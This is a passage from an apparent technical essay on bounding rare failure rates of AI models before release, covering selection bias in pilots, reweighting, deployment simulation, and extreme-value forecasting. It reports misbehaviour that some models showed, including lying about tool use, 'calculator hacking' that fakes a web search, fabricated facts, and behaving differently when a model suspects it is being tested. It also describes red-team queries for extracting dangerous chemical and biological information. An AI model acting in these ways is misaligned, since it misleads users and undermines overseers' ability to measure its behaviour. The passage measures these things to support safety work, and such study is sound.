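When Λ*u* is small, the adjusted bound is close to Λ*u*. If the pilot gives a bound of 0.1%, the adjusted bound is 0.2% for Λ = 2, 0.99% for Λ = 10, and 9.1% for Λ = 100. If *u* is a 95% bound, the adjusted bound is too, provided the true ratio is no larger than Λ.

An ordinary confidence bound that ignores the ratio can be too low far more often than it should be. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 200 and Λ is 10, so about one in 2,000 pilot sessions fails. Most pilots of 3,000 independent sessions would then have at most two failures. The usual 95% upper bound would be below one in 200 almost every time, instead of one time in 20.

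Some refinements of Aronow and Lee's method help little when the outcome is whether a failure occurred. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) narrows the range by assuming that the outcome's distribution has a certain shape, such as symmetry or a single smooth peak. That is reasonable for blood pressure, but the distribution of a yes/no outcome depends only on its rate, which is the quantity being estimated.

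A more useful refinement, from *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022), lets known traits affect selection to any degree and limits only the variation in selection that those traits leave unexplained. A developer who knew that its volunteers made too few payments could correct for that by reweighting, and Λ would then have to cover only unrecorded differences. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in medicine. It estimates a model's worst-case performance in an unobserved target population and tests the estimate on simulated and real selection in patient data.

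### How large must the ratio be before the claim fails?

Nobody knows the true Λ, so it often makes sense to turn the formula round. If the safety case claims a failure rate below *t*, the claim survives as long as Λ is below

Λ\* = *t*(1 − *u*) / (*u*(1 − *t*))

*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes what medical statisticians call a tipping-point analysis, in which the analyst calculates how large a hidden bias would have to be to overturn a given conclusion. This is helpful when researchers struggle to name a plausible size for the bias in advance.

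The developer originally claimed a rate below one in 1,000. Even if all 3,000 sessions were independent and the reviewers perfect, Λ\* would be 1.002, so practically any selection against failures would defeat the claim. With the more realistic bound of 0.49%, the claim fails even without selection. With that bound, a claim of 1% would fail at a ratio of 2.1, and a claim of 5% at about 10.8.

The developer then has to argue that the real ratio is smaller than the tipping point. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* works through such an argument with simulated patient questionnaires. The treatment's benefit would vanish if the treated patients who didn't respond were 7.2 points worse off than the statistical model predicted. Known differences between responders and non-responders accounted for 4 to 6 points, so a further hidden difference of 7.2 was at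 the edge of what was plausible, and the paper classes the result as sensitive. Without an observed difference for comparison, a reader can't tell whether a tipping point of 7.2 points, or a ratio of 2.1, is large.

For an AI pilot, one possible comparison is the mix of tasks. In the earlier example, payments make up one in a hundred pilot sessions and one in ten after release. If all serious failures happen during payments, the pilot under-represents failing sessions about tenfold, so Λ is about 10. If only half of the serious failures after release happen during payments and the rest are spread evenly over other sessions, Λ is about 1.7. The developer can measure the two shares of payments fairly well, at least if an older product shows what ordinary users do. But a pilot with no failures can't show where failures happen, so the developer has to judge that from engineering knowledge of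 the system.

UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers, also gives a sense of scale. It invited about 9.2 million people and enrolled 5.5% of them. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Selection Bias in Observational Studies* (Tudball, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) reports that death rates among participants aged 70–74 were 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women. These correspond to selection ratios of about 1.9 and 2.2. If self-selection alone can halve the observed rate of a serious outcome, a ratio of 1 for an AI pilot is hard to defend. Pilots that vet their testers and block risky websites, as Anthropic's browser pilot did, probably have larger ratios, though how much larger is a guess.

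A third approach measures selection with events common enough to count in both the sample and the wider population. *Observed and expected serious adverse event rates in randomised clinical trials* argues that serious adverse events show whether people in a trial had better outcomes than ordinary patients, whereas the common check of how many patients the entry rules would exclude does not. Trials must report every serious adverse event, whatever its cause. Most are hospital admissions or deaths, which health services also record for everyone else. If a trial is representative, its rate of these events should be similar to the rate among ordinary patients. *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* makes this comparison with linked hospital and death records from Wales.

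An AI developer could do the same with, for example, payments that users reverse within an hour. If reversals were four times as common in an older product's general traffic as among the volunteers using that product, that would suggest a ratio of about 4. This would be better evidence than comparing the two groups' ages or job titles, because it concerns something going wrong. The developer would still have to judge whether serious failures follow the same pattern as reversed payments.

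Tudball and colleagues show that response rates, population averages of recorded traits, and knowing whether a trait makes selection more or less likely can also narrow the range. The last is often easy to supply. For example, a developer may be fairly sure that its volunteers are at least as cautious as the public, even if it doesn't know how much more cautious they are.

### Sessions that could not have entered the pilot

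The ratio works only if every kind of session had some chance of entering the pilot. If a kind of session had no chance, its under-representation is infinite and no finite Λ can cover it. For example, if the volunteers all used the assistant in English, the pilot has no data on sessions in Turkish. It also has no data on banking if the developer blocked banking sites, or on anything that only large companies do if no company took part.

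Call the fraction of the target population that could not have entered the pilot the uncovered share, *w*. For these sessions the developer is back to Manski's worst case, in which all of them might fail. If *b* is the bound for the other sessions, after applying Λ, the bound for the whole release is

(1 − *w*) · *b* + *w*

The second term doesn't depend on the pilot. If the uncovered share is 2%, or 600,000 sessions, no number of volunteers can bring the bound below 2%. Even an uncovered share of about 0.5% is too large to support a claim of 1% if *b* is 0.49%, the value that assumes no selection among the covered sessions.

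The uncovered sessions are unlikely to all fail, and a developer may have good reasons to assume a lower limit. If it could defend a failure rate of at most one in ten for Turkish and banking sessions, the second term would shrink from 2% to 0.2%. That limit must rest on something other than the pilot, such as separate tests in Turkish or a confirmation step before every bank transfer. The developer could also keep the uncovered sessions out of the release, for example by leaving the banking block in place. The safety claim would then cover fewer sessions, and the developer would have evidence about the kinds that remain.

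### From 0.1% to 6.6%

The running example can now go through all the steps in order. Take a selection ratio of 10, from the payment example, and an uncovered share of 2%. The selection step starts from the unrounded bound of 0.486%:

10 · 0.00486 / (1 − 0.00486 + 10 · 0.00486) = 4.66%

and the uncovered share then gives

0.98 · 4.66% + 2% = 6.6%

| Step | Input | Upper bound | Failures in 30 million sessions | Where the input comes from |
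|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random sessions | 0 failures in 3,000 | 0.10% | 30,000 | Counted in the logs |
| Repeat users | Similarity of 0.1 between one user's sessions | 0.39% | 117,000 | Judgement, perhaps from an earlier version's failures |
| Missed failures | Reviewers detect 80% | 0.49% | 146,000 | Measured with planted failures |
| Selection | Λ = 10 | 4.7% | 1.4 million | Judgement, with some measured comparisons |
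| Uncovered share | *w* = 2% | 6.6% | 1.97 million | Estimated from expected use, with an assumed worst case |

With no failures observed, the upper bound on the failure rate seemed to be one in 1,000 sessions, but it is now one in 15. Selection raises the bound the most, by a factor of almost ten.

Only the first row is a plain count. The reviewers' sensitivity is also measured, but only for failures like the planted ones. The developer can estimate the uncovered share from what people do with its other products, though the estimate will miss uses nobody has thought of. In a pilot without failures, the selection ratio and the similarity between one user's sessions are largely matters of opinion. It would be wrong to call 6.6% a 95% bound without disclosing this, because the 95% holds only if the inputs other than the count are at least as pessimistic as the truth.

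Since two of the inputs are so uncertain, a safety case should show what happens when they change. The evoke and evoke+ trials in Alzheimer's disease did something similar for missing data, according to *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease*. Their analysis included two-way tipping-point analyses, which look for combinations of departures from the main assumptions that would change the conclusion. For the pilot, with the first three steps unchanged, the bounds are:

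| Selection ratio | No uncovered share | *w* = 0.2% | *w* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49% | 0.69% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.97% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| 50 | 19.6% | 19.8% | 21.2% |

A claim of 1% holds in only three of the twelve cells. With a selection ratio of 2, it fails even when the uncovered share is 0.2%.

### Are bounds this wide any use?

A developer might object that nobody can make a decision with a bound of 6.6%, because an excellent assistant and a rather bad one could both get it. Tudball and colleagues make a similar complaint about Aronow and Lee's bounds, which they say are often implausibly wide even for reasonable limits on the selection. Cautious assumptions can also add up to an unlikely case. If the developer picks a pessimistic value at each step, the final figure assumes that all of those values hold at once, which is less likely than any one of them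 holding.

These are good reasons not to treat 6.6% as a forecast, but they don't make 0.1% a better bound. That figure comes from the same formula with Λ set to 1 and *w* to 0, and those values also need a defence. A developer that finds 6.6% absurd presumably has grounds for this, such as the confirmation step before payments or years of experience with a similar product. It should include those grounds in the safety case, so that critics can examine them and the bound can be lowered accordingly.

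Data from past releases could also replace some of the guesswork in choosing Λ. Meng suggests using the correlations from each state in the 2016 election to guide the plausible range for the next one. A company that has piloted and released several products could similarly calculate past selection ratios by comparing the rate of some common harmful event in each pilot with its rate after release. Even five or six such ratios would be a better basis for Λ than a round number like 10, and the company could weight the possible values by how often they occurred instead of always using the worst.

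The width also helps a developer decide what to do next. Recruiting 1,000 volunteers instead of 100, with 30 clean sessions each, would lower the bound from 6.6% to 2.5%. Recruiting 10,000 would lower it only to 2.05%, because the uncovered share remains. If the developer instead kept its original 100 volunteers, left the uncovered kinds of session out of the release, and found convincing evidence that the selection ratio was no more than 2, the bound would be 0.97%.

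## Can the sample be corrected to resemble deployment?

If a developer knows how its volunteers differ from later users, it can give more weight to the kinds of session that were too rare in the pilot instead of relying on an assumed limit on selection. A developer that already runs a similar product can also test the new model on requests that real users have sent.

### Reweighting and its conditions

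Suppose that 2,700 of the 3,000 pilot sessions came from experts and 300 from novices, and that the developer expects novices to account for 80% of sessions after release. Each session is weighted by its group's share of deployment divided by that group's share of the pilot, so a novice session gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and an expert session gets 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22.

The weighted failure rate is the sum given at the start, Σ *P(x)* · *q(x)*, with *P(x)* taken from expected use and *q(x)* from the pilot. A single failure would give an estimate of 0.27% if it occurred in a novice session and 0.007% if it occurred in an expert session. Without weights, the estimate would be 0.03% in either case.

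Apart from chance error, the weighted estimate is correct under three conditions:

1. The developer has recorded the traits that drive both selection and failure.
2. Every kind of user in deployment appears in the pilot.
3. Behaviour within each kind carries over from the pilot to the release.

Recording the right traits is usually the hardest part. If the novices who volunteer are more careful than other novices, and careful people run into fewer failures, then weighting by expertise counts each careful novice eight times and still leaves out the careless ones. A trait that affects who volunteers but not who runs into failures can safely be ignored, and weighting on it only widens the interval. The two largest American vaccination surveys weighted their respondents to match the population on traits such as age and sex, but their estimates were still far too high.

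A kind of user who never appears in the pilot can't be given a weight, because the calculation would divide by zero, so deployment sessions from that kind of user belong to the uncovered share. More traits need to be recorded, but each added trait makes such gaps more likely. Five traits with four values each make 1,024 kinds of user, so 3,000 pilot sessions would average fewer than three per kind, and many kinds would have none.

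Behaviour in the pilot may also fail to carry over to deployment even if the developer has data on every user trait and the pilot includes every kind of user. For example, the pilot's novices may have had a support line or tried the assistant on a spare account. Their sessions would then fail less often than those of deployment novices who have neither, and reweighting the sample would not correct this.

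### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make a sample less informative, because the result depends heavily on a few sessions. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

where *w* is the weight of each session. The weights add up to 3,000, and their squares add up to about 19,333, nearly all of it from the novices. That leaves 9,000,000/19,333, or about 466 effective sessions. With no failures, the 95% bound is about 0.64%. This ignores clustering, as does the rest of the example.

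An exact calculation gives a higher bound. Let *p*ₙ be the novices' failure rate and *p*ₑ the experts'. The pilot has a 5% chance of containing no failures when

(1 − *p*ₙ)^300 · (1 − *p*ₑ)^2700 = 0.05

Many pairs of rates satisfy this equation, and the bound is the largest value of 0.8*p*ₙ + 0.2*p*ₑ among them. This maximum occurs when the experts never fail and the novices fail 0.99% of the time. Multiplying the novice rate by 0.8 gives a bound of about 0.80%, or roughly 240,000 failures in the release.

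The two results differ because Kish's formula calculates the variance of a weighted average by assuming that every session has the same variance, which here means that novices and experts fail equally often. If only novices fail, the same calculation gives 300/0.8 = 375 effective sessions, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.80%. A pilot without failures can't rule out that only novices fail, so a safety case should use the stratified bound. Kish's formula is still useful for comparing pilot designs.

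The selection-ratio formula gives the same bound as stratification when sessions are independent and the ratio is 8, the novices' weight. Reweighting therefore measures part of a ratio that would otherwise be guessed. Any selection within the two groups needs its own ratio, and if that ratio were 2, the bound would be about 1.6%.

Extra expert sessions would not lower the 0.80% bound, but raising the number of novice sessions from 300 to 2,400 would bring it back to 0.10%. The novice sessions should come from many people. At 30 sessions per person, 300 sessions would come from only ten novices. If the correlation between one user's sessions were 0.1, those 300 sessions would be equivalent to 77 independent ones, and the bound would be about 3.1%.

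### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Weighting can only change how much each observation in the pilot data counts. A developer with an existing product can also use what OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues sampled users' messages uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each sampled message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another OpenAI model, following fixed instructions, labelled each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies labelled with each kind became the forecast for that kind.

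Since the messages come from ordinary use, the sample reflects how common each kind of request is without reweighting. The users also weren't volunteers in a trial. The method covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The study covered deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. Eleven of the 20 categories were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned misaligned behavior, such as making up a tool's results.

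The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

After release, the same grader labelled real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the team compared the observed rates with the forecast. This is a fair test of whether the simulation resembles deployment, but it can't test the grader, because any failure the grader overlooks will be missing from both the forecast and the observed rates.

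### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, the correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the realised rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

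The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. The correlation calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

The table gives six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

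| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's clearest success was in forecasting lying about tools. The rate tripled between models, and the simulation anticipated nearly all of the rise. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety case.

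The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was a sharp fall to 1.7 in 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Over 30 million replies, that means about 10,600 incidents instead of about 500. An ordinary confidence interval would have given little warning. In a sample of 200,000 conversations, a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 is three or four cases, and even with four, the 95% upper bound would be only about 4.6 in 100,000.

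Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the previous model's rates, and the data did not support it. For each category they computed

−(*K* · ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) · ln(1 − *p*)) / *N*

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of cases the grader found in *N* real replies. The score is low when the forecast made the observed count unsurprising. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of the old rates (*p* = 0.66). Its large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

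The two earlier versions of the analysis did not support the hypothesis either. The March forecasts were also slightly worse than the old rates on average (*p* = 0.64). The April forecasts were slightly better, but not by enough to rule out chance (*p* = 0.20). After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like worse predictors than they were. It corrected the error, although this weakened its case, and reported all three versions.

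Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes it hard to beat a prediction that each rate will stay the same. The simulation was closer than that prediction in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is a reasonable defence of the simulation, since a developer most needs warning of large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so the developer can't trust the simulation only in those cases.

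The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the usual tests. It also predicted the GPT-5.4 rates more accurately in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation of their registered hypothesis because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. Prompts chosen for their difficulty are useful for finding weaknesses but seem to be a poor guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use.

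### Changed conversations or an unfaithful test?

A forecast made this way can go wrong for two reasons. People may send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one, or the test environment may differ from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release, as well as on GPT-5.2's:

- To measure the effect of the environment, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own conversations with its real ones. The conversations are the same kind in both, so a gap must come from the test setup or from chance.
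- To measure the effect of changed conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own conversations with its simulated replies in GPT-5.2's. Here the test setup is the same in both.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was sampling software that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

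That is encouraging about the choice of sample, because a few months of old conversations were a decent stand-in for the next few months. But the finding applies to successive versions of one chatbot, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. OpenAI encountered such a change when its staff began using a model built for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured, and the company paused access.

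A developer could usefully make the same comparison for a pilot by running its already released assistant under pilot conditions and checking whether the failure rate matches the one in its live service. If the rates differ for similar users and tasks, something about the pilot is distorting the result, and recruiting a more representative group won't help.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on the revised simulation. For GPT-5.5, simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the latter gaps were too large to be due to chance. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared simulations of the two models, so that any distortion affecting both equally would cancel out. It forecast, for example, that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

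These figures measure how closely the environment resembled deployment, not whether a forecast came true. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare the forecasts fairly with the outcome. It said it would prioritize such comparisons in future. A developer that wants credit for its forecasts in a safety case should keep the old measurement running alongside the new one, at least until it has scored the forecasts.

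### Traffic and failures out of reach

The simulation left out enterprise, API and file-attachment traffic. It also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, except in a separate experiment on internal use. A claim about all of OpenAI's users would have to count this traffic in the uncovered share. The check after release used the same filtered traffic, so the good match between forecast and outcome is no evidence about companies or people who upload files.

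A sample can also be too small to reliably reveal rare failures. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in about 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's real conversations. They assumed that their automated audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour at the 0.003% rate would occur about 20 times, on average, in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

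The rule of three would have given a threshold about seven times lower, because it requires only one occurrence of one kind of failure that reviewers can already recognise. An audit for unknown failures needs several examples before reviewers can notice a pattern.

The audit found nothing new, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but a new behaviour just below the threshold could still occur about 860 times in 30 million conversations. The assumption about ten occurrences also has little support. The only evidence is that the audit, run retrospectively on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking, which was fairly common in that model.

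For behaviours that the grader already knows, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which is still far rarer than the volunteers' pilot could detect. Suppose the assistant's developer had replayed 200,000 conversations from an older product and found no serious failure. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.0015%, or 450 failures in the release. Multiplying that by 21, the worst error for GPT-5.4, would raise it to about 0.03%, or 9,500 failures, which is still below the 30,000 allowed by the pilot's most generous bound.

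This isn't a proper confidence bound, because the next error could be worse than a factor of 21. The comparison also overstates how faithful the simulation would be for the developer's assistant, because it covers only single replies in a chat. The assistant acts on websites and accounts, which a faithful simulation would also have to reproduce.

### Simulating an agent's surroundings

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, all of which depend on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some services.

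They tested realism by showing a language model judge the real and simulated continuations of the same task and asking which was real. The judge would pick a perfect simulation half the time. It picked theirs 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% with it. But a simulation only has to seem plausible to pass this test, and a plausible response from a bank's website may not be what the bank would have sent.

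Realism also matters because evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make it act differently than it would in deployment. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about how it was being overseen. Such remarks appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, at a close rate in simulated ones, and in 0.84% to 76% of transcripts from conventional evaluations, depending on the evaluation.

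The match was much poorer in later work with coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. In the original traffic, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%. On the same tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour and Sol 73. Astra may have behaved better because it more often suspected a test.

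OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model wrote that it suspected a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This reduces the worry, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose tasks differ.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors and developers launching their first product have no private logs to replay. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats, so they were volunteers too.

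Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found a correlation of 0.65 between rates on WildChat and real rates. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11. WildChat also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though that behaviour didn't exist when people wrote the messages.

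Errors of this size limit what a safety case could claim. A developer who predicts one failure in 100,000 from public data should allow for one in 9,000 before considering anything else. The errors were about 37 times as large as for other categories in the six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have no more than two user messages, and such short chats are weak evidence of how an assistant will behave when it spends half an hour working through someone's accounts.

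## Can rare failures be forecast from near misses?

So far, each session has counted only as a pass or a failure, but some of the passes may have been close calls. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe reply on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. If a volunteer's request would lead the assistant to pay the wrong account once in 500 attempts, the log of a single attempt will probably look as clean as that of a request that could never go wrong.

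*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes measuring this difference by each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model responds to that query with a specified behaviour. A developer can estimate it by running the query many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Even a sample with no failures then provides a probability for every query, and the highest probabilities show how close the sample came to a failure.

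### A line through the ten riskiest queries

A deployment much larger than the sample will almost certainly include queries riskier than any in the sample. Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of the *M* queries in the sample.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high. For the *i*-th highest score, this is *i*/(*M* + 1). Then fit a straight line, ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten points.
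4. For a deployment of *n* queries, extend the line to a share of 1/*n*. This gives ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back into a probability through *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The double logarithm gives a score with no upper or lower limit, so any point on a line drawn through the scores converts back into a valid probability. A line drawn through the raw probabilities would eventually pass 100%. A probability of 0.01% has a score of −2.22, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37.

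Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. In one, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of draws above a score falls roughly linearly once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues support their choice of this family with an analogy to training, where a model's error falls predictably as computation increases. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove that any particular model will follow one.

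To apply this to the volunteers' pilot, take one request from each of the 3,000 sessions and treat the requests as independent. Suppose that the highest elicitation probability is 0.2%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and the eight in between fall exactly on the line. The highest score is then −1.827, at a share of 1/3,001, and the tenth highest is −2.220, at a share of 10/3,001. The line through them has *a* = −5.85 and *b* = −18.70. For 30 million requests, ln *n* is 17.22, so

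ψ = −(17.22 − 18.70)/(−5.85) = −0.253

and *p* is about 28%. The same line gives a forecast for each size of release:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.2% (measured) |
| 30,000 | 1.5% |
| 300,000 | 5.9% |
| 3 million | 15% |
| 30 million | 28% |

So although no request in the pilot failed more than once in 500 attempts, the forecast is that some request in the release will fail more than one time in four. This matters most if an attacker sends that request, because they can send it again.

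The line also gives a forecast of the number of failures. Its ten points cover the riskiest 10 in 3,001 requests, or about 100,000 of the 30 million. Adding up the forecast probabilities for those 100,000 gives about 110 failures if each request is sent once. Estimating what the rest of the release adds would require the other 2,990 measured requests. The rule of three allowed 30,000 failures, so near misses can be far more informative than passes. But 110 is a single forecast with no confidence level, whereas 30,000 is a 95% bound. The forecast is also sensitive to a few measurements. If the highest measured probability had been 0.4%, and the points had followed a straight line from there to the same tenth value, the forecast for the riskiest request would be 49% instead of 28%.

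### How accurate were these forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each chemical or agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract the information. The team used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

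The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time. For comparison, the team fitted a normal curve to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln *p* follows a log-normal distribution. That forecast was too low 72% of the time, and by larger amounts. A curve fitted to every query mostly reflects the ordinary ones, which may not predict the most dangerous ones well.

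The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by over three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were small in absolute terms. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal forecast hardly improved.

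The gap in accuracy between the two methods was much wider for forecasts of how often queries would exceed a given risk when the sample contained few or no such queries. The line was wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, and the log-normal curve by a factor of 2,000 or more.

In most of these tests, the team calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact, or of a keyword within it, because this takes a single pass through the model. A model can reveal the same fact in other words, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller, more realistic test, the team sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in the reply. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. When no query in the sample had succeeded more than half the time but one in the larger set did,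 the forecast gave a warning three times out of four.

The method also worked reasonably well without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields like sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve. They caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match what it does in open-ended work.

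The deployment sets were at most about a thousand times as large as the samples, because measuring the actual outcomes for billions of queries would cost too much. The planned release is 10,000 times the size of its pilot. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, and it may, but their data can't confirm this.

The larger problem for a pilot is that every test drew the sample and the deployment set from the same pool of queries. The method assumes a shared pool, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the pools differ. They suggest that a developer could get representative queries from past usage or a small beta test. The volunteers' pilot is a small beta test, but its users chose to take part. If they rarely make payments, the ten riskiest requests may all concern calendars and email, and the line through them would forecast risk for a release whose users also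 rarely make payments.

### When the sample lacks a kind of request

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors in such a forecast come from. They divide the error into three parts:

- **Chance.** The ten highest scores vary from sample to sample. Apart from a scaling factor, this part is the same for every model. With ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average.
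- **Curvature.** The true scores may not follow a straight line. If they rise faster than the line as queries become rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high.
- **A missing kind of input.** The deployment may contain a rare, risky kind of query that the sample happens to lack. This always pushes the forecast down.

The third part can be very large because the line contains no information about the missing kind. If that kind makes up a share ε of the sampled population and δ of the deployment, the chance that it is absent from a sample of *M* but present in a deployment of *N* is

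(1 − ε)^*M* · [1 − (1 − δ)^*N*]

Suppose that one request in 10,000 asks the assistant to pay an invoice from a scanned letter. A random sample of 3,000 requests would have a 74% chance of containing no such requests, although the release would contain about 3,000 of them. If volunteers make these requests only a tenth as often as later users, the chance rises to 97%. Even if ten near misses from other kinds of request fell exactly on a straight line, extrapolating from them could fail to predict failures on the invoice requests.

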